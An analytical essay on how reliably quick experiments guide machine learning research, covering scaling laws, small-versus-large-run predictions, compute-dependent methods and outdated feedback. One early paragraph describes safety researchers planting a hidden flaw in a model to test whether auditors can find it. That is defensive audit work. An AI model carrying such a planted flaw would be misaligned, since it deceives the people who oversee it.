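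Quick measurements can mislead in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. One common method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Within hours a researcher can measure how accurately the features reproduce the original activity, but this doesn't show whether they correspond to anything the model uses in its reasoning. If she trains 50 versions and keeps the most accurate, she has chosen by a proxy. Relying on a proxy can do harm, as in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, where drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths among patients who had survived heart attacks.

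Researchers can sometimes create the missing label by training a hidden flaw into a model, giving the model to colleagues who don't know about the flaw, and seeing whether they can find it with a new method. This gives a clear answer in days, but a method that works on planted flaws may still miss natural ones, which may be harder to find.

Some safety research can still get fast feedback. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a case in which AI systems working without help beat human experts on a safety research problem. Once a researcher has devised a score for a safety question, agents can work on it as they work on training speed. But she has to decide whether the score captures what people worry about, and she may not find out whether she was right until a model fails in use.

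### Where machine learning's feedback is denser

The table compares machine learning with other sciences decision by decision. The times are approximate and apply to a laboratory that has the compute it needs.

| Decision | Machine learning | Other sciences | Is machine learning's feedback denser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which small change to try, with a fixed score | Minutes to hours | Days to months for many laboratory experiments | Yes, usually by a wide margin |
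| Whether a change belongs in a flagship model | Months, often mixed with other changes | Years for a drug in trials | Somewhat |
| Which method to build a project on | Days for a pilot, months for the project | Months to years | Yes for pilots, less so for the project |
| Which unscored problem to study | Years | Years | Hardly |
| Which agenda to follow for a decade | A decade or more | A decade or more | No |

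A system could plausibly train on tens of thousands of results if they come from small changes measured by a fixed score. Mathematicians who use proof-checking software get comparable feedback on single steps, so even this kind of feedback is not unique to machine learning.

The choice of method is the most interesting case because researchers can speed up its feedback. A machine learning student with three candidate methods and a day of compute can pilot all three, while a biologist might have to choose one and wait. The agents in the July case studies had the same opportunity but used it poorly. They could train on this kind of choice if someone ran many projects to completion from the same starting point. Telling a 20% success rate from a 30% one would take 580 runs. At 100 GPU-hours per run and $2 per GPU-hour, these would cost about $116,000, which an AI company could easily afford but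 a doctoral student could not. This would work only for projects whose success a program can score.

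## Whether small experiments predict results at large scale

Researchers run small experiments as substitutes for large ones that cost too much to repeat. A small result is therefore a useful label only if the option that does better at small scale also does better at large scale. Anyone with enough compute can test this by training models at both scales and comparing the results.

### How often a small model picks the winner

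Developers usually choose between two data recipes (ways of selecting, filtering and mixing a model's training text) by training a small model on each and using the recipe that does better. They seldom train a large model on the other recipe, so they don't find out how often the small-scale comparison led them to the wrong choice. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained large models on the lower-scoring recipes too.

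Their 1,050 models cover every combination of 25 recipes, 14 sizes and 3 random seeds. The models have between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The suite took about 820,000 GPU-hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of recipes for which the small experiment picks the recipe that wins at large scale:

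$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } (\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B)(y_A - y_B) > 0}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_A$ is the small experiment's prediction for recipe $A$, and $y_A$ is the average score of the three billion-parameter models trained on it. The product is positive when the prediction and the result are both higher for the same recipe. Guessing would make it positive 50% of the time.

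Ranking the recipes by 150-million-parameter models' scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, or roughly 240 of the 300 pairs. Each of these small models used only about 2% of a large model's compute, because compute grows with parameters times data and the suite scales both together.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a more elaborate method, which fits a curve to each recipe's results at several model sizes and extends it to the largest. None led to better decisions for the same compute. This is surprising because a curve, unlike a ranking at one size, can predict when one recipe will overtake another as models grow. The curves often seemed to cross, but random variation made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

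The "large" models in this test were small by commercial standards. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters multiplies compute by about 44, but Meta used more than 50,000 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as the suite's largest models needed. Training 25 recipes at that size to check the rankings would be far too expensive.

### What an accuracy of 80% costs

Suppose a team has eight candidate recipes and runs a knockout tournament between small models. The best recipe has to win three contests. If each contest picks the better recipe 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it survives with probability

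$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51.$$

With 64 candidates and six rounds, the figure is 26%, so a team that relies entirely on small runs will often discard its best idea.

The calculation is too simple because it treats every comparison as equally hard. The 80% is an average over lopsided pairs, where the small-scale result is nearly always right, and close pairs, where it is often wrong. Choosing the worse model from a close pair loses little performance. If small-scale and large-scale scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, decision accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so 80% implies a correlation of about 0.81. The top scorer among eight small models would then average 1.15 standard deviations above the mean at large scale. The true best would average 1.42, so the team gets 81% of the possible gain.

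That should be enough for a company that only wants a good recipe, especially if it can try the top two or three at full size. It is more of a problem for someone learning research taste, because better judgement would help most with the close calls, where the label is not much better than chance.

### Seeds and benchmarks

Some of the errors come from chance. Even among the billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some recipes. If two recipes differ by one point and both are this noisy, a single run of each picks the better recipe about 64% of the time, and an average of three runs does so 73% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 22 runs of each. The large-scale ranking in DataDecide also rests on three noisy runs per recipe, so even a perfect small experiment would have scored below 100%.

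How well small experiments predict large-scale results also depends on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target already ranked the recipes fairly well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted better than guessing were partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a low-compute way to tell good benchmarks from bad ones. They defined signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among a group of models, and noise as how much one model's score varies across its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), both relative to the average score. Neither predicted a benchmark's decision accuracy well by itself, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

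The 16 subjects with the best ratios in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. Other researchers had found a lot of wrongly marked questions in many of the subjects with the worst ratios. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also raised decision accuracy, by 2.4 points for the average score over 30 benchmarks.

The largest improvement came from scoring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of whether it gets the answer right. Two small models that fail every coding problem tie at zero accuracy, but one may still assign a much higher probability to the correct programs. With this change, decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters rose from 77.0% to 83.7% on the 30-benchmark average. On a set of hard maths problems, it rose from 51%, about chance, to 90%.

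The maths result is less impressive than it looks because Heineman and colleagues used the same score for the small and large models, so they also changed how they judged the large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that on two maths benchmarks, probabilities from small models predicted only which large models would give the correct answers higher probabilities, not which would solve more problems. So a developer who wants a model that solves maths problems still doesn't know which recipe to use.

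### The same data, a different learning rate

The results of small runs also depend on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. DataDecide used the same settings for all models of a given size, whatever their data, but a company would tune the settings of its large model to suit the data it had chosen.

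Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a popular dataset with a version from which they had removed more of the repeated text. The original was better at one learning rate, and a slightly higher rate reversed the result. They explain this with an approximation for how one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes a model's error on test text, $\ell_{\text{val}}$:

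$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell.$$

The first term is the improvement from moving in the direction computed from the training data, and it is larger when that data resembles the test text. The second term is the effect of curvature ($H$), which can cancel some of that improvement if the step is too long. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so changing the learning rate can change which of two datasets is better. For example, if one dataset improves the model by $10\eta - 30\eta^2$ and another by $9\eta - 20\eta^2$, the first is better at learning rates below 0.1 and worse above 0.1.

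Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. They tested it on 23 data recipes, using large models that they had tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three families of small model at very low rates. Under the normal-curve assumption used for the knockout, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%.

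So a good part of the 20% error may come from how people run small experiments rather than the size of the models. But the largest models tested here also had only 1 billion parameters. The low learning rate works because it ranks data by similarity to the test text, so the ranking can only be as good as the choice of that text.

### Why small models hide the scaling law

Researchers who change a model's design instead of its data can use a scaling law, a formula for how the error falls as models grow and see more data. The usual form is

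$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, or error in predicting text, $p$ is the number of parameters and $d$ the amount of data. (Here $\eta$ is a constant, not the learning rate.) The second term is the error from having too small a model and the third is the error from having too little data. The irreducible error, $\epsilon$, remains however large the model gets. A researcher estimates the five constants from small runs and uses them to predict the loss of a large one.

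Mistakes in these estimates can be expensive. A 2020 study concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data, which led them to train several early language models on too little text. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to methodological choices that affect small models most, including how thoroughly researchers tune them.

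Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that too little hyperparameter tuning is the main reason scaling laws have seemed unreliable below about 100 million parameters. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. For each size, they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. How they counted parameters, which researchers often argue about, made little difference.

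Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include a setting that good 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. With so few tries, some model sizes get close to their best loss and others fall well short, which creates scatter that hides the curve.

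Lourie and colleagues also estimate that the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter falls towards one as models grow. If that number is $\gamma$, the expected gap between the best setting found and the best possible shrinks roughly as $M^{-2/\gamma}$ after $M$ tries. Quadrupling the number of tries divides the gap by about 16 when one hyperparameter matters, but only by about 2 when four do.

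Researchers without a large budget can run many small experiments. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs cost about $500 at most. A researcher who tries four settings and concludes that an idea failed may not have found the right settings. If so, her conclusion is a wrong label for anyone learning research taste from it, even though it looks like a clean experimental result.

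### A question that took the field three years

Lourie and colleagues tested their method on a real decision, where to put normalization layers in a transformer, the standard design for language models. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the model to keep them in a manageable range. The original 2017 design put them after each main block of computation (post-norm), and a 2018 variant put them before (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is greatest in deep models, which are expensive to train.

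The new test trained pre-norm and post-norm models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using 128 to 512 random settings in each case. Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million, so all 1,535 runs together used about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion. Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested.

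Beyond those sizes, the answer depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible error. When Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own, the fitted curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, but with a shared value pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm after weighing all the evidence, including how hard post-norm was to tune. Their conclusion is sensible, but they knew the accepted answer before they started. A stronger test would use the method on an open question and then train the large models to check the prediction.

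Their other results show why the long extrapolation failed. They estimated the same law several times from separate samples of 128 runs, and the estimates agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible error. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Let $c$ be compute, with the smallest run as 1, and take two possible laws:

$$1 + c^{-0.25} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 + 1.2\,c^{-0.186}.$$

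The two laws never differ by more than about 0.02 between $c = 1$ and $c = 64$, a range of 4 to 34 million parameters. At $c = 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 4 billion parameters, they differ by 0.14. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the laws using slightly noisy small runs, even though the predictions are quite different for a model that is still small by current standards.

The method also doesn't apply to changes of data. It uses loss to compare designs, which works because models that are trained on the same data and reach the same loss turn out to have about the same abilities. When the data changes, two models with equal loss may be good at different things. Data recipes therefore have to be compared on benchmarks, as in DataDecide, and those comparisons are noisier.

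### Extrapolating a shorter distance

One way to avoid unstable predictions is to run the small experiments closer to full scale. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, for systems that recommend films or predict ad clicks. They trained each modified system at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, fitted a curve to the results, and accepted the change if the calculated probability of at least a 1% improvement at full scale exceeded 90%.

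Across more than 40 changes to models, training methods and data, the curves fitted closely. Adding larger runs moved the estimated probability of improvement towards 100% for changes that helped and towards zero for those that hurt. One change added film genres to the text that a language model reads before recommending a film. It made a Llama model worse at small scale and better at full scale. The same change hurt a Qwen model, so the result did not carry over to a similar model.

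The fitted curve failed for a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters, perhaps because the genres lengthened its input by about 30% and a model that small could not use the extra information. Chen and colleagues expect such failures to be rare. The greater drawback is the amount of compute the method needs. When model and data shrink together, a half-scale run needs a quarter of the compute, and the five runs together need 55% of a full one. The method therefore saves only 45% of the compute, compared with a 50-fold saving in DataDecide.

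### Reinforcement learning and agents

Most of this evidence comes from pretraining, but developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether short runs predict long ones when language models practise maths problems. They fitted the share of problems solved, $R_C$, as a function of compute, $C$:

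$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ is the steepness of the climb, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the score has made half of its total gain. With the best recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000.

This worked only for stable training recipes. Some of the choices they tested made training unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a shorter run would not have shown. They also ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the fits were more reliable without them, so the method can't use a pilot shorter than that. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings near 0.6 that varied by about 0.02, so the method can't separate recipes whose ceilings are too close together. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings.

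Predicting the second half of a run from the first half is also easier than predicting a large model's results from a small one's. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for training runs up to 100 times larger in two video-game environments. The predictions were much better for Elo scores, which rate players by comparing them with one another, than for the average reward per game. In one of the two games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, so extrapolating from small budgets could have given the wrong size.

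There is less evidence on agents, which use tools over many steps. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding more environments for agents to practise in improved them faster than adding more recorded attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and task tested. The fitted exponents shifted by up to 0.05, which is a lot when the smallest was about 0.1. Much as with the scaling laws for small pretrained models, only the qualitative result carried over.

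Tuning may be a bigger problem in reinforcement learning for agents than in pretraining. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and notes that larger models may respond differently to rewards and need different exploration. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning is extremely sensitive to hyperparameters, especially in larger models. Lourie and colleagues found that pretraining gets easier to tune as models grow. If both are right, a researcher can tune a pretraining recipe on small models and use it on large ones with little adjustment, but would have to retune an agent's training at full scale.

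### Questions that wait for the large run

Small runs are good at identifying ideas that are much worse than the alternatives, if researchers have tuned each option. They are also useful for comparing model designs on the same data, such as finding which of two architectures is easier to train. Researchers need the large run to settle close comparisons, to find out whether a recipe's training becomes unstable, and to test data meant to teach abilities that small models lack. For example, they can't use a small model that solves no maths problems to find out which data would teach a large one to solve them.

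Random errors in small experiments need not prevent learning research taste. If one label in five is wrong, distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 20% one takes about 490 labels, which one GPU can produce in less than two days of five-minute experiments.

Crossovers do more lasting harm than random error because they consistently favour ideas that show gains early, so a learner who runs more small experiments becomes more confident in the same mistake. To learn which kinds of change tend to reverse, she needs cases where she has seen both the early measure and the final outcome, as with any surrogate. Such cases are scarce. DataDecide cost about $1.6 million, and its 300 pairwise comparisons come from only 25 recipes, all of them changes to data.

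## How the value of an idea changes as compute grows

A comparison between two training methods can be accurate when a researcher makes it and wrong five years later, because developers can afford larger and larger training runs. An idea that lost to the standard method in 2021 may beat it in 2026. Repeating the 2021 experiment would not have revealed this, since the idea was worse at the training run size used then.

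### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. A gain of 2 means the new method reaches the same error with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means the new method is worse. People usually quote one number for each idea, but the gain may depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function $f(C)$, defined so that the old method with compute $C$ does as well as the new one with compute $C/f(C)$.

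Take an invented idea whose gain rises with compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs):

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{19}}\right)^{0.2}.$$

At $10^{16}$ FLOPs the gain is 0.25, so the idea needs four times as much compute as the baseline. It breaks even at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, and at $10^{22}$ the gain is 4. A five-minute run in Karpathy's loop uses roughly $10^{17}$ FLOPs, where the gain is 0.4, so his agent would discard the idea every time.

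Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. A laboratory that starts at $10^{16}$ FLOPs and grows at that rate breaks even after

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 4.1} \approx 4.9 \text{ years}.$$

Until then, every properly run test labels the idea as bad. The idea takes another two and a half years to halve the cost of training. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that growth in compute will fall from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year once funding stops rising. At the slower rate, the 4.9-year wait would become about 20 years.

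### Where a 22,000-fold improvement came from

Anson Ho and others compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That gain could have come from many good ideas that each added a little, or from a few whose value rose as training runs grew. Anyone trying to learn research taste from this record needs to know which explanation is right.

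Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, returning one part of it to an older version in each experiment. Putting the normalization layers before the main blocks instead of after them gave a gain of 1.87. A newer optimizer, the rule for updating a model's parameters, gave 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44. Most other changes gained less.

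The separate gains also did not multiply. Their product suggests that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that reads text one token at a time, but the measured figure at this size was 7.9. Undoing one change at a time can give each change too much credit, because the older part might work worse in the modern model than it did in its original one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

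They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The Transformer's lead grew from 7.9 at an easy error target to 29 at a harder one. The error above the irreducible level fell as $C^{-0.093}$ for the Transformer and $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. Finding the compute at which the two errors match gives

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28},$$

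so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the lead. The invented idea's exponent of 0.2 is therefore realistic. But the Transformer was ahead at every size they measured, so small experiments would have understated its value without rejecting it.

Extended to a typical notable model of 2023, at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, the lead is 352. That figure assumes developers followed the 2020 advice on balancing parameters against training data. Switching to the corrected 2022 advice multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Changes that help equally at every size add 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same:

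$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88.$$

Two changes whose value depends on scale therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed improvement. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from the Transformer becoming more valuable every year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only a few of their specialised sub-networks for each token. As budgets grow, these models get about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they don't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because their assumed lead over those stays at a factor of 2. The yearly gain over LSTMs therefore reflects the growing value of the Transformer, an idea from the previous decade, and isn't evidence that recent research was going well.

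### What the reconstruction rests on

The largest Transformer in these experiments used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, by the usual approximation of six per parameter per token. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times higher, so the 352 depends on the fitted lines staying straight far beyond the range of the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860, compared with the original 3,360. The 88% is more robust than the total, since the two changes still received most of the credit in these tests.

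The contribution from the 2022 advice comes from a formula rather than an experiment, and nobody knows how many developers had followed the 2020 advice. The LSTM results also depend on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each size, but Lourie and colleagues found that models this small can need hundreds of random settings before a scaling law becomes reliable. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. The very close fit of their curves to the data doesn't show that they found the best settings.

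The 22,000 estimate is itself uncertain. Whitfill argued in 2025 that larger models tend to look more efficient for reasons unrelated to their algorithms, and that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold, to less than the 3,360 that the reconstruction already explains. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* also puts the possible error at close to a factor of ten, but accepts that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the gain.

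Gundlach and colleagues may also have erred in the other direction by giving mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute, one of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and the other of 20 at $10^{20}$. These estimates differ, but using either one would raise the share that depends on scale.

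### Methods that lose early and filters that win early

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call a method compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm in small training runs but helps in large ones. They tested this distinction by training models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of the methods they expected to be compute-dependent modify attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention shares stored information to save memory.

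| Method | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.870 | 1.350 |

Both attention methods hurt the smaller model badly and the larger one only slightly. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their distinction. But neither attention method had a gain above 1, and the supposedly independent methods lost about half of their advantage, so all four gains moved towards 1. Two model sizes are also too few to show where a trend leads. Sparse attention reached a lower error than the standard method on the larger model, which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1.

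A test that counts only training compute would undervalue multi-query attention at any scale, because its main benefit is faster inference. In the original tests, it cut the time to produce each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

Filters for training data are a clearer case, and their value changes in the opposite direction, falling as compute grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five filters to a sample of 670 million tokens of web text. The strictest kept 2.1% of it. A model of 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on the text from any of the four looser filters, and longer training looked unlikely to close the gap. Models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions after enough passes over the data. Larger models seem able to learn something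 even from poor text, including documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

Filtering web data still makes sense for now. Mohri and colleagues scaled up their samples to 10 billion tokens, then predicted that training on a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens would not beat training on a filtered version of it until at least about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the largest models of 2028 at about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOPs. If compute then grows 1.4-fold a year, the remaining 20-fold increase would take about nine more years. For models that learn from images and text, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes a much earlier crossover. Keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best at the smallest compute budget, but looser filters worked better with 20 times as much compute.

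These results complicate Patel and Han's *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026). They trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that, at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better models a gain of only 3.7. Their comparison starts after the Transformer, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who also found small gains from later model changes. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in larger models, and that many model improvements mattered because they made larger runs possible, so their result may not mean that data is the better direction to work on.

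### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers have repeatedly preferred ideas that look good at today's scale. He describes a pattern in four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system.
2. This helps at first.
3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. General methods that can use far more compute, mainly search and learning, overtake the system.

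In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search also prevailed in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton blames researchers for working as if compute were constant, when much more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it rises 69-fold during a three-year project. A researcher who compared methods at the start of such a project could have interpreted the evidence correctly and still chosen the wrong method.

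The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale has kept winning but asks how wide a range of problems this holds for. Games provide a clear score and unlimited practice, and speech provides plentiful recordings, so these cases may be weak evidence about problems that have neither. Sutton also chose examples in which the compute-intensive method eventually won. Someone who learned to judge research only from these examples would support every compute-intensive idea, including those that never succeed.

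Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* raises a different objection, that the returns to compute are poor. With the Transformer exponent of 0.093, halving the reducible part of the error takes about 1,700 times as much compute, or more than five years of growth at the historical rate. Sutton could still be right, because a method that scales badly can still scale better than its rivals. But a cleverer method could help as much as years of growth in compute budgets.

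A third objection is that smaller models now often beat much larger ones. DAIR.AI's summary of *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay by Sara Hooker, gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the older BLOOM 176B and Falcon 180B. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and BLOOM on less than 0.4 trillion, so Llama's training used roughly twice as much compute. Falcon is better evidence for Hooker's argument, since its training used about five times as much compute as Llama's.

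### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats the ability to scale as a property of a method, but Hooker (2020) argues that it also depends on the machines. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives, which then look like bad ideas.

Many ideas that are recognised late needed equipment that their inventors did not have, and neural networks are an example. Kunihiko Fukushima described an early network for recognising images in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten digits in 1989. General-purpose processors were too slow to train large versions, but graphics processors, developed for video games, turned out to be good at the necessary arithmetic. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two of them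 to train the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, with 15.3% errors against 26.2% for the runner-up. Until then, feedback on the idea had been mostly discouraging.

Hardware may not fully explain the success. The contest's 1.2 million labelled images were also new, and the winning network used training techniques that earlier researchers lacked. Hooker acknowledges that it's hard to model what would have happened with different machines.

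Another reply, from *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), is that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on approaches that work on existing machines, even though it delays others. A researcher with three years of funding may be right to prefer an idea she can test. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers influence hardware too, and advises them to anticipate future machines and develop algorithms for them before they are widely available. But a researcher who does this has no hardware to test her ideas on, so her feedback comes even later.

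The Transformer benefited from the same luck. It processes all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits graphics processors, while an LSTM has to take them in order. Compute-equivalent gain leaves out this advantage because it counts operations, not how quickly a machine performs them. Hooker worries that more specialised chips make it increasingly costly to try ideas that don't fit them. Such ideas would then get few labels, positive or negative.

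### Labels that go out of date

Feedback is nonstationary when the value of a choice changes over time. Unlike noise or confounding, nonstationarity can make a label wrong even if it was accurate when the learner received it. Pooling decades of research results averages out luck, but it also mixes in lessons from machines that nobody uses any more.

Some people who study the automation of research treat taste as a capital stock, like a company's machinery. Observing experiments adds to the stock, which depreciates as people forget and as the frontier moves away from what they learned. An AI system with complete records needn't forget, but its old lessons would still lose relevance.

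Suppose that a researcher gets $n$ labels a year and that the value of her existing labels falls by a share $\delta$ each year. Her stock then approaches

$$\frac{n}{\delta},$$

the level at which new labels just replace the lost value. Take the doctoral student who finishes three projects a year, and suppose that her lessons lose 30% of their value annually. She will never have more than ten projects' worth of current experience, even after 40 years. She needed 137 to show that she chooses well. The 30% is a guess, and the right figure surely differs between decisions. Skill at debugging probably lasts much longer than a sense of which model design is promising.

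Decision theorists study the same difficulty in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks from several options, like slot machines, and sees only the payoff of the one she picked. If the payoffs drift, averaging her whole record gives a precise answer to an old question, while averaging the last few results gives a noisy answer to the current one. Let each result have noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let the option's true value take a random step with variance $\tau^2$ between results. The average of the last $w$ results then has an expected squared error of about

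$$\frac{\sigma^2}{w} + \frac{\tau^2 w}{3},$$

which is smallest when $w = \sqrt{3}\,\sigma/\tau$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, she should use about 17 results and ignore anything older. Her typical error is then about a third of the noise in a single result.

If she could get results ten times as fast, the option would drift less between them, and she could average about 55 results. Her typical error would fall by 44%. Ten times as many results would cut the error by 68% if there were no drift. Faster experiments therefore still help a learner whose field is changing, though less than in a stable field.

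A drifting bandit also requires a different strategy, because an option the learner rejected may have become the best. Researchers would likewise have to retry their failed ideas now and then. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, researchers who retest an idea after each tenfold increase would do so about every 20 months. This would counter the hot stove effect, but a laboratory with hundreds of rejected ideas could retest only some of them.

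### Learning to ask how an idea scales

Random drift is a pessimistic model because compute budgets have mostly grown. A judge who expects them to keep growing can consider how an idea's gain changes with compute, as well as how large the gain is today.

She could test the invented idea at $10^{16}$, $10^{17}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOPs and find gains of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.63. The idea loses in all three tests, but its gain rises 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and extrapolating this trend gives a gain of 1 at $10^{19}$. For each method, the three runs together use about 11% of the compute of one run at $10^{19}$. If every measured gain is off by about 10%, her predicted gain at $10^{22}$ would typically be between 2.8 and 5.6, which is close enough to the true value of 4 for her to keep the idea.

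Sanderson and colleagues suggest guessing before the first test whether a method depends on compute and, if it seems to, not dismissing it because of small-scale results. This advice is risky without a measured trend, since anyone with a failing idea can claim it will work at a larger scale.

Even a measured trend can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the gain from following the 2022 advice on parameters and data instead of the 2020 advice, assuming the 2022 advice is correct.

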